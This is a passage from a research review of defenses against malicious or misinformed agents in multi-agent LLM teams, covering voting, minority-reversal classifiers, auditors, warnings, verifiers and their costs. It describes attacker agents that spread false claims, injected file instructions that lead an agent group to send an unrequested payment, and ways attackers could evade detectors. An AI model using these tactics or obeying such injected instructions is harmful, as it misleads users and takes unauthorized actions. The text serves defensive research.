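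*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested recovery without a period of isolation. Groups of twelve agents voted on whether to dismiss a security alert, and six of the agents became attackers that always voted to dismiss it. The attack continued until at least three quarters of the honest agents had voted to dismiss for three rounds in a row. The researchers then replaced the attackers with new agents, removed them, or made them honest again but kept their memories from the attack. In all twelve runs, the honest agents no longer had a majority for dismissal within nine rounds.

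That majority later returned in all four runs where the researchers had removed the attackers, and in none of the others. Four runs per response are too few to rank the responses, especially since the runs were followed for different lengths of time and smaller groups fluctuate more. The results do suggest that a group can recover with a formerly malicious agent still in place, at least if the cause of its behaviour is gone. The agents tested remembered only their last five interactions, so the results may not apply to agents with long memories.

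Trust scores could in principle let a flagged agent regain trust, but the existing rules suit this poorly. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a score moves halfway towards 0.5 every 30 days. An agent with a score of 0.1 would reach 0.3 after a month without doing anything, so an attacker could simply wait. *AGENTCAP* requires good behaviour, and an agent needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to recover from a single anomaly that lowered its score from 0.8 to 0.56. An agent in the sandbox has no permissions, so it may be unable to produce normal outcomes.

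A trial period could solve this. The developer would first have to clear any false memory and repair any faulty tool. During the trial, the specialist would keep reading and answering, but its answers would go only to a verifier, which would check them against its own database queries. An attacker could behave well until the trial ended, so the specialist should get back the right to delete rows last, if at all.

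## When do these defenses silence an agent that is right?

Suppose five agents discuss the bus line. Four repeat the figure of 12,000 riders, and the fifth, which has opened the operator's records, reports 1,200. A majority vote rejects the fifth agent's figure. An outlier detector flags the agent, and if the agents rate one another, its trust score falls.

All three methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. This is reasonable if the agents make independent mistakes. With two possible answers and agents that are each right 75% of the time, the dissenter in a four-to-one split has only about a 4% chance of being right. But if the other four all copied one agent, the vote is one judgement against another, and the dissenter is right half the time.

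In experiments with honest agents, a wrong majority overrode a correct answer in roughly 5% to 10% of cases. Methods that examine how the agents argued can recover some of these correct answers, but researchers have mostly tested them without lying agents.

### How many flagged agents are sound?

A detector can also silence many sound agents simply because faulty ones are rare. The table shows what to expect over 100 runs of a five-agent team with a detector that catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

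| | One faulty agent in every run | One faulty agent in one run of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents | 100 | 1 |
| Sound agents | 400 | 499 |
| Faulty agents flagged | 90 | 0.9 |
| Sound agents flagged | 40 | 49.9 |
| Share of flagged agents that are sound | 31% | 98% |

Most published tests resemble the middle column, since they put at least one attacker in every group. Ordinary use is probably closer to the right-hand column, where the detector would flag at least one sound agent in about 41% of the runs that have no faulty agent. For at least half of its flags to be correct there, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound agent in 550. With the error rates in the table, silencing every flagged agent makes sense only if a false message does at least 55 times as much harm as losing a sound contribution.

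This calculation assumes that the detector wrongly flags sound agents at random. If it reacts to disagreement, the sound agents it flags will mostly be dissenters, which are also the agents most likely to have information that the others lack. Tests on easy questions can miss this problem. The graph detectors hardly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but every agent in those groups could answer the questions alone.

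### How often is the minority right?

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three agents discuss 1,754 questions from six test sets for two rounds and then vote. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for when to side with the minority would have raised this to 84.3%.

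The minority was right in 47% of splits on common-sense questions but in only 14% on WinoGrande, where the agents had to work out what a pronoun refers to.

He and colleagues attribute these wrong majorities to errors that models share because they learned from similar data. The 25.5% alone does not show this, because three independent agents that are each right 75% of the time, choosing between two answers, would also produce a correct minority in 25% of their splits. However, such agents would split on 56% of questions instead of the observed 39%, and their majority would be right 84% of the time instead of the observed 74%. These differences suggest shared errors, although the discussion before the vote may have caused some of those errors.

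*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases from six medical systems whose agents play different specialists. A language model checked each discussion for ten kinds of failure and judged that the systems had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. Medical experts reviewed 400 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with 54, mostly because the model had reported a failure that they did not see.

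In one case, the agents had to decide whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The radiology agent correctly said they were enlarged, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents said they were normal. The lead agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but still followed the two-to-one majority.

Deferring to the specialist is not always safe either. In another case, two agents kept their answer about a pelvic scan, but the lead agent followed the radiology agent instead. Zhu and colleagues counted this as a failure too, because the lead agent relied on the radiology label without checking the image. They found such reasoning in 28.76% of cases. In the brain-scan case, all three specialists ran on the same model, so the "radiology" label was only part of one agent's instructions and weak evidence of greater skill.

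Suppression became more common in later rounds, rising from 3.75% of the lead agents' first summaries to 17.4% of their second and 18.75% of their third. This may not mean that longer discussion is harmful, because only 310 of about 4,800 audited discussions reached a second summary, and these were probably the hardest cases.

### Deciding when to overrule the majority

Siding with every minority would be far worse than voting. He and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, Minority Sentinel, to decide when to reverse a two-to-one vote. It uses 22 features of the discussion, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether either side introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by rating the quality of the arguments.

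| Rule for split votes | Good reversals | Bad reversals | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the discussion and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Perfect rule | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

He and colleagues argue that GPT-4o failed as a judge because it has the same blind spots as the agents. Another possible reason is that right majorities were three times as common as wrong ones. GPT-4o could tell them apart to some extent, since it reversed 40% of the wrong majorities and 18% of the right ones, but its bad reversals still outnumbered its good ones. Minority Sentinel reverses a vote only above a confidence threshold chosen to protect right majorities. A judge with a similar threshold might also have improved on the vote.

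The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test set using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With a single threshold for all six sets, the gain was at most 1.08 points. The classifier also did much better on some subjects than on others. On school maths, it made eleven good reversals and no bad ones, perhaps because a minority that finds an arithmetic error can point to it. On WinoGrande, it made only one reversal, which was correct.

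AgentAuditor compares the arguments themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge steps with similar meanings into a tree that branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each branching point, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then selects the branch with the better facts and logic.

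In one example, the agents had to work out a pizza order. One group mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a person named Kate, who was not in the question. The auditor rejected both lines of reasoning and chose the minority answer, which was correct.

An auditor might still favour the branch with more supporters, so Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, chosen so that it could not identify the correct one by counting supporters. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer on GSM8K (school maths) and AMC (competition maths).

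| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model as judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Whether such a method beats voting depends on how often the minority is correct. Among questions that either the majority or a minority answered correctly, AgentAuditor beats voting at the GSM8K rates if the minority was right on more than 4%, while the model used as judge does so only if the minority was right on more than 61%. At the AMC rates, the threshold for AgentAuditor is about 9%. The AMC rates are less certain because they could come from as few as 12 questions with a correct majority and 55 with a correct minority.

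AgentAuditor also needs a visible flaw in the reasoning. If two branches differed only in whether the operator's table shows 1,200 or 12,000 riders, an auditor without the table would have no good reason to choose one over the other.

### Dissent that disappears before the vote

Neither method can recover a correct answer if the agent that held it has already given in. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied this with questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" The agent first answered correctly by itself. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

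To answer such a question, a model has to work out an intermediate step that nobody in the conversation mentions, which is Spain here and a city or university in other questions. Ni and Zou estimated from each model's internal activations which words it was close to producing. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the correct intermediate step was among the 100 highest-ranked words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place or university of the same kind. The difference was 22 to 24 points for Gemma and the larger Qwen model, but only 3 for Llama. At least three of the models therefore still represented the correct intermediate step while stating the wrong answer.

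This does not show that the agents believed their original answers. Strengthening the signal for the correct intermediate step sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Voting on answers inferred from the agents' activations is also no better than voting on their stated answers, which were at least as accurate in the first round of free discussions between copies of each model.

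Whether an agent could see its own first answer had a large effect on how often it gave in. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Gemma and the larger Qwen model also gave in more often, but Llama gave in less often, on 71% instead of 90%. Keeping an agent's earlier answer in its context may therefore help some models keep a correct answer, but developers would have to test each model.

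Even when a dissenter speaks up, the majority may not change its answer. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave small teams of agents logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and one may do either. Discussion raised the share of four-character puzzles the teams solved from 17% to 69%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority switched to the right answer 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5-mini and 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Such reversals were rare, but they contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change.

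Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe when a small correct minority can grow. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. If it speaks up, its dissent prompts others to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this leads to the right answer than away from it. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer then multiplies by roughly

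1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires c, the share of disagreements that agents hide, to be below γ / (γ + a). With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the limit is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% per round if they hide 70%.

The researchers tested the model on tasks that give each agent a different part of the evidence. As predicted, teams generally gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four test sets. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide fewer disagreements and increased the gain from discussion. But when a further experiment made agents state every disagreement, only one of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, benefited.

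Models that reason at length before answering voiced more dissent than GPT-4o-mini, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and shared mainly the evidence for their own choice. Many of the recoveries that the model failed to predict happened after an agent revealed a decisive clue. Asking each agent for all its evidence, including what contradicts its answer, may therefore be more useful than asking only whether it disagrees.

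### Protecting dissenters without protecting liars

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of four different models with what they could have achieved by following the best agent on each question. The teams fell short by 6% to 41%, depending on the test set, and still fell short by 4% to 24% when told which agent had the most expertise. In tasks such as ranking survival equipment for a crash on the moon, non-experts often proposed a middle position instead of accepting the expert's ranking, and larger teams did worse relative to the expert. However, this tendency to compromise can also protect a team.

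Pappu and colleagues also gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that averaging diluted the saboteur's influence just as it had diluted the expert's. If so, a rule that gives lone dissenters more weight would increase the influence of both. The sabotage tests had no expert on the team, so they don't show whether agents could tell an expert from a saboteur.

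In six of the nine cases where Minority Sentinel wrongly sided with the minority, the minority agent behaved much like one that was right. It kept its position, added seemingly independent arguments or sounded confident. An attacker could do all of this on purpose. In six of the nine cases, the mistaken agent was also the one instructed to resist conformity, so an instruction that protects honest dissent can make a mistaken agent look more credible.

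He et al. and Yang et al. tested their methods on ordinary mistakes, not deliberate lies. With honest agents, Minority Sentinel overturned only 9 of 511 correct majorities, but that rate could be much higher if one agent were trying to trigger a reversal. AgentAuditor may be harder to fool because it examines the arguments, but an attacker could give it a consistent argument based on an invented figure. Filters that let each agent judge the messages it receives have been tested against adversaries, but they can discard a correct minority answer if the receiving agent is overconfident.

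Keeping dissent on record is a more modest remedy. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors the vote count, the dissenting agents' reasons and any unresolved contradictions along with the final answer. In the brain-scan case, a doctor would then have seen that the radiology agent disagreed and could have looked at the image again. The study did not test whether this leads to better decisions. If a dissenter is lying, leaving its claim in the conversation could keep the falsehood circulating, as happened in Yan and colleagues' tests. It may be safer to store the dissent where a verifier and the user can read it but the other agents cannot.

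Checking a claim before excluding the agent that made it can greatly reduce wrongful exclusions. Suppose the system from the first table sends every flagged agent's claim to a verifier, which confirms 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones, independently of the detector. If every run has one faulty agent, the share of excluded agents that are sound falls from 31% to about 5%. If only one run in 100 has a faulty agent, that share falls only from 98% to 86%, but the number of sound agents excluded drops from about 50 to 5 per 100 runs. The verifier also raises the faulty agent's chance of escaping exclusion from 10% to 19%.

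A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another detector that looks for disagreement would probably flag the same dissenters again. The operator's records are a better check because they don't depend on how many agents agree. If they show 1,200 riders, the team can accept that figure from an agent that four others contradict, and reject a figure of 12,000 from an agent equally outnumbered. If nobody can reach the records, the team can report both figures with the evidence for each. That would preserve a correct dissent, but it would also let a malicious agent cast doubt on a correct answer.

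## How much accuracy do the defenses gain, and what do they cost?

A fair test of a defense has to measure its effect on correct work as well as on false claims. It should also compare the defense with methods that use fewer resources to get the same protection, but few published tests do.

### What a fair test measures

Suppose a developer runs the bus-line team 100 times with a planted ridership figure and 100 times without one, under three arrangements. All the numbers are invented.

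| | No defense | Block every message | Check and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs with the false figure in the report | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Attacked runs with a usable report | 98 | 0 | 95 |
| Attacked runs with a correct report | 35 | 0 | 78 |
| Clean runs with a correct report | 90 | 0 | 87 |
| True claims blocked or changed | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Tokens per run | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Model calls per run | 4 | 1 | 10 |
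| Seconds per run | 40 | 10 | 90 |

Blocking everything is useless, as the next rows show, even though it has the lowest cost and an attack success rate of 0%. Usable completions and accuracy under attack need separate rows because a report can avoid the planted figure and still get the revenue wrong.

If every test run includes an attacker, a defense appears to add far fewer tokens than it would in ordinary use. Under attack, checking uses about 25,600 tokens per correct report, only 12% more than the 22,900 used with no defense, because so many undefended runs fail. In clean runs, it uses 23,000 instead of 8,900.

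Tokens largely determine the price, but a defense's token count may not reflect how many calls it makes or how much delay it adds. Ten calls that run in parallel add little delay, whereas a check that must finish before the next agent starts delays the whole chain. A late correction also leaves more work to redo. Xie and colleagues found that 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had built up before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before a correction at step 6.

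Researchers should report when a defense starts, because filtering false claims from the first message is easier than correcting them after they have spread. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, the corrective defenses start only after round 5, when the fabricated claim has already circulated for several rounds, so the test mostly measures how well they undo its effects.

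The false positive rate depends on what happens to claims that a verifier can neither confirm nor refute. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a strict checker on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The checker certified only about 23% of the claims, and human annotators judged that 78 of the 85 certified claims could be traced to the agent's files. Treating all the others as false would have rejected more good claims than bad ones. A looser check, which accepted any number that appeared anywhere in the agent's output, passed 87% to 95% of the numbers that agents had attributed to the wrong source. A single accuracy figure would hide both problems, so a test should report how many claims a verifier decides and how often those decisions are right.

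### Comparing a debate with a simple vote

A group can look robust because most of its agents never read the false claim. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the effect of discussion. None of the agents was malicious, but some received a misleading passage along with the question.

The researchers took 1,142 questions about common sense, moral judgement and facts. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plain false statement and rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour and satire, which gave 10,278 passages. They tested the passages on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and filler text of similar length usually lowered it by at most 6 points, so the harm came from the false content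 rather than the added length.

In the debates, three copies of a model discussed a question for at least three turns, and one, two or all three of them had the false passage. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with an exposure-matched baseline, in which three copies of the same model answered independently, the same number of them had the passage, and the majority decided. The table shows accuracy on 114 moral questions when the debate also ended in a vote.

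| Copies with the false passage | Llama, debate | Llama, vote only | GLM, debate | GLM, vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 90.4% | 89.5% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 80.7% | 87.7% | 77.8% | 85.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 56.1% | 35.1% | 59.6% | 38.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 43.3% | 32.2% | 44.2% | 20.2% |

With one misinformed agent, the Llama debate lost about 10 points of accuracy, while the vote lost only 2. A misinformed agent on its own lost 57 to 81 points on these questions, depending on the model, so the debate seems to protect the group very well unless it is compared with the vote. Across all models and question sets, a debate with one misinformed agent was never significantly better than the vote, and on the moral questions it was worse for all three models.

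The result reverses when most agents are misinformed. A vote then usually picks the wrong answer, while a debate gives the agents a chance to notice the mistake. Debate beat the baseline by up to 24 points when the group voted, and by up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided. The exception was Llama on common-sense questions, which did worse in debate at every level of exposure.

These figures describe unusually effective misinformation. Becker and colleagues used only the 395 questions whose plain false statement had passed a check by two judge models. On the common-sense and moral questions, passages that passed did three to seven times as much damage as the rest. The misinformed agent also had more influence when it spoke last. Uninformed agents that disagreed with it then adopted its answer 24% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. A test that always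 lets the attacker speak last could therefore make a group look much weaker than a test that varies the order would.

### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues tried two defenses. The first was a sentence in every agent's instructions telling it that any extra information might be wrong and to check it against its own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false passage, this warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and up to 28 points when the last speaker decided. Under voting, the gain was statistically clear in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. With only one misinformed agent, the gain was smaller, at most 10 points, because the other two often outvoted that agent even without the warning.

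When a vote decided the answer and the passages were true or absent, the warning caused no statistically clear loss of accuracy. The changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, but some of these tests had only 98 questions, too few to rule out a larger loss. When the last speaker decided, the warning lowered GLM's accuracy on common-sense questions by 7 points without any passage. It lowered accuracy by 5 points with three true passages and raised it by 23 with three false ones. At those rates, the warning would improve accuracy overall if more than about 18% of the passages were false.

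The second defense was a verifier that read the finished debate and listed every claim that the question did not support. The agents received this list before they gave their final answers and voted. The list changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but did not significantly improve accuracy for any model or question set. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 77.2% with Llama and from 84.2% to 76.3% with GLM.

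Those losses are relative to a control in which the agents wrote their final answers and voted again without the list. Relative to the original votes, the losses shrink to 3 and 5 points and are no longer statistically clear. Voting again alone raised Llama's accuracy from 79.8% to 84.2%. Without this control, researchers could easily have credited such a gain to the verifier.

Becker and colleagues suggest that the list arrived too late, after the agents had settled on their answers. Its content may also have been a problem, because absence from the question doesn't distinguish a false claim from true background knowledge. The verifier also had no search tool, so we can't infer much from this result about verifiers that can open the operator's records.

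These experiments give two baselines that use few tokens: independent answers and a one-sentence warning. A three-agent debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, roughly ten times as many as three independent answers. Developers of a defense that uses many tokens should show that it performs better than independent answers using the same total number of tokens. They should also put the warning in the undefended system's instructions, because otherwise the defense may get credit for protection that the warning alone could provide.

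Neither baseline fits every team. The analyst and the writer in the bus-line team do different jobs, so they have no shared question to vote on. The analyst would not learn from the warning how many people ride the line, and Becker and colleagues did not test the warning against an agent that lies on purpose.

### When the attackers are the majority

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, compared debating groups with single agents under six kinds of attack, using 356 tasks and 3,958 test cases. They define an amplification factor:

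amplification factor = rate for the group / rate for a single agent

The rate can be the share of correct answers that an attack turns wrong, or the share of tasks in which an agent reads or changes something without permission. A factor below 1 means that the group reduced the attack's effect. The factor was 0.74 when the researchers planted false documents to change answers. It was between 1.2 and 3.0 for unauthorized actions on office, travel and banking tasks when they hid instructions in a file.

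In one banking task, the user asked only for an address change. The attack directed the agents to a real bill of 98.70, which contained payment instructions. An agent working alone read the bill and changed only the address. In the group, two of the five agents at first recommended paying the bill, and all five recommended it after one round of discussion. The orchestrator, which makes the final decision, then sent the money.

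The factor should appear beside the two rates it is calculated from, because it becomes infinite if the single agent never makes the error, however rarely the group does. The comparison behind the 0.74 also didn't match exposure. The single agent always had the false documents, while two of the five agents in the group had clean copies. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the clean copies and not from the debate.

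Liu and colleagues also had three of five GPT-4o agents argue for the same wrong answer. This changed the final answer on 28.30% of the questions that the group had answered correctly without an attack, which is consistent with 15 of 53. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the attackers succeeded mainly by influencing the orchestrator rather than the other agents. A simple majority vote would have done far worse, because the attackers held three of the five votes. The orchestrator could compare the evidence behind each answer, and it kept the right one on most questions.

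The 3.26% may understate the influence on honest agents. In one run, two honest agents correctly named *Avatar* as the highest-grossing film. After reading three reports that named *Avengers: Endgame*, they called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. Neither adopted the false answer, but the orchestrator no longer had a clear case for the right one, and it cited the agreement among the other three agents.

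Using a better model made more difference than many defenses. The same attack changed 6.90% of correct answers when every agent used GPT-5, and 3.28%, or about 2 in 61, when every agent used GPT-6 Astra. Many defenses have published results only for GPT-4o-mini and models of similar strength. They may prevent far fewer errors on a current model because there are fewer to prevent.

### Falsehoods that agents hold but do not repeat

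Most tests measure the spread of false claims by reading the agents' messages. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, also questioned the honest agents in private. Ten agents discussed one fact for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three attackers who kept repeating the same false answer. After every round, each honest agent answered the question in a separate call that the others could not read.

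Across six models and three sets of questions, an average of 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer when there was no attacker, 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7% of them. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message usually ignored the claim or hedged.

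The private question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so some agents might have just summarised what the others said. Huang and colleagues therefore asked again for each agent's own view, and the share with the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. The size of the gap is less certain, because the judge model may have missed implied endorsements. In other experiments, agents privately held the right answer but publicly agreed with the majority, so messages can either understate or overstate how many agents hold a false answer.

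These rates are much higher than the 3.26% in MADBench, but the set-ups differ. MADBench's agents were GPT-4o, had access to documents on many of the questions, and had one round of discussion. Huang and colleagues' longer discussion explains only part of the gap, since five of their six models reached half of their final level within one round.

Because of this gap, clean messages are weak evidence that a defense works. A filter could remove every repetition of the 12,000 riders figure while the writing agent still relied on it. Asking each agent privately after every round would reveal this, but would add one call per agent each round.

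Clean accuracy would not reveal it either. Two of the models, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B, knew 85% of the facts in one set before the discussion, but with three attackers, HY3 gave up 25% of those facts and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

A failure can also be invisible in the final output. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta et al., 2026) describes a deployment agent that merges instructions from two colleagues into a configuration file. The file is complete and passes every check, but it lacks the verified software image that one colleague specified. The paper therefore measures a "consensus pollution rate", the share of later responses that endorse a planted false statement or silently rely on it. The rate ranged from 17.7% for GPT 4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. This measure detects a falsehood that has not yet damaged the result, but it still depends on what agents write to one another.

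### The defenses side by side

The table gives one result for each main defense. An arrow separates the result without the defense from the result with it, and a dash marks a missing entry. An attacker counts as adaptive if it knew about the defense or changed its tactics to avoid detection.

| Defense | Test | Gain | Cost | Clean result | Adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Inspector | Three coding agents, one faulty | Problems solved: 43.3% → 75.0% | One extra agent reads every message | 76.2% → 76.8% | No |
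| ARGUS | Planning tasks, four models | Tasks completed: 71% → 78% | – | – | No |
| Gates at every handover | Chain of four, company filings | Altered figures surviving: 60.7% → 16.2% | Quality score 4.16 → 3.93 | – | No |
| PCM | 712 false reports of logged events | Lies accepted: 712 → 10 | – | 69 of 83 honest messages accepted | No |
| Message filter, Balanced | Four agents, disguised claims | Runs free of the claim: 2% → 90% | 30,844 tokens and 180 seconds per usable result | – | No |
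| Credibility scores | Five agents, three faulty, school maths | Accuracy: 65% → 75.5% | – | – | No |
| Watchdogs with reputation | Five agents, two adversarial, MMLU | Accuracy: 69.3% → 84.3% | – | 86.9% → 88.2% | No |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Seven agents, one adversary, MATH-500 | Accuracy before and after discussion: 55.7% → 62.1% | 91 model calls instead of 7 | – | No |
| G-Safeguard | Eight agents, three attackers, MMLU | Agents wrong: 38% → 18% | – | Within 2 points, on CSQA | No |
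| BlindGuard | Same as G-Safeguard | Agents wrong: 38% → 22% | – | Within 2 points, on CSQA | Partly: told to imitate correct reasoning |
| Tracing influence back from the answer | Five agents, MMLU | Accuracy: 76% → 85% | – | – | Yes: accuracy 2 to 3 points lower |
| INFA-Guard | Random network, MMLU | Agents wrong: 41.0% → 15.0% | – | – | – |
| STAR | Five agents, two cooperating attackers, MMLU | Accuracy: 47% → 81% | – | – | No |
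| One-sentence warning | Three agents, all misinformed, voting | Accuracy: up to 18 points higher | No extra calls | 6 points lower to 3 higher | No attacker |

The rows cannot be ranked because they don't all measure the same thing. The message filter shows a much larger change than STAR, but its figure counts runs without the planted claim, whereas STAR's counts correct answers. Self-Anchored Consensus compares the same agents before and after they talk, while most other rows compare a defended team with an undefended one. The starting points also differ, and a defense can add at most 24 points to a team that is already right 76% of the time.

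The same defense can do well in one test and poorly in another. Against false memories, G-Safeguard cut attack success from 23% to 4% in one of the BlindGuard experiments but only from 51% to 40% in the SAIGuard experiments, which defined success differently. The table's results for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard can be compared with each other because both defenses faced the same attacks on the same groups of agents. Even so, their ranking reversed when the attack differed from the one G-Safeguard had trained on.

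Fewer than half of the rows in the table have a clean result, and only the message filter has figures for both tokens and time. The shortage of tests against adaptive attackers may be a more serious gap. Most of the attackers followed a fixed plan, so the gains show how well a defense handles attacks that weren't adapted to it. An attacker that studied the defense would probably do better, although the table's one direct test of this found only a small loss.

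### When is a defense worth its cost?

A defense is worth using if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs in tokens, delay and spoiled work:

q × r × H > c + f × L

Here q is the share of runs that contain a harmful false claim, r is how much the defense lowers the chance that the claim reaches the output, and H is the harm if it does. The extra cost of every run is c, the chance that the defense spoils a sound run is f, and the resulting loss is L. The formula assumes q is small, so nearly all runs are sound.

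As a rough example, the message filter's Balanced setting cut the share of outputs infected by disguised claims from 98% to 10%, so r is 0.88. It used about 23,500 more tokens than an undefended run, or 12 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. If one run in 1,000 contains a disguised claim, the filter pays for itself once an error does about $140 of harm. If it also spoils one sound run in 100, at a loss of $20 each time, the threshold rises to about $360, and the spoiled runs cost more than the tokens. The filter's tests did not measure f, the share of sound runs it spoils.

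The gains from several defenses also can't simply be added together. If a warning in the instructions already stops half of the false claims, the filter can prevent only the other half, so an error has to do twice as much harm to justify the filter. It makes sense to start with the defense that needs the fewest resources and judge each further one by the errors it prevents beyond those already stopped.

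The harm also varies within a run. A person reading a draft can fix a mistake in a few minutes, but a payment may be impossible to recover. In the banking task, checking the user's request just before the transfer would have taken one call and stopped a payment that all five agents recommended.
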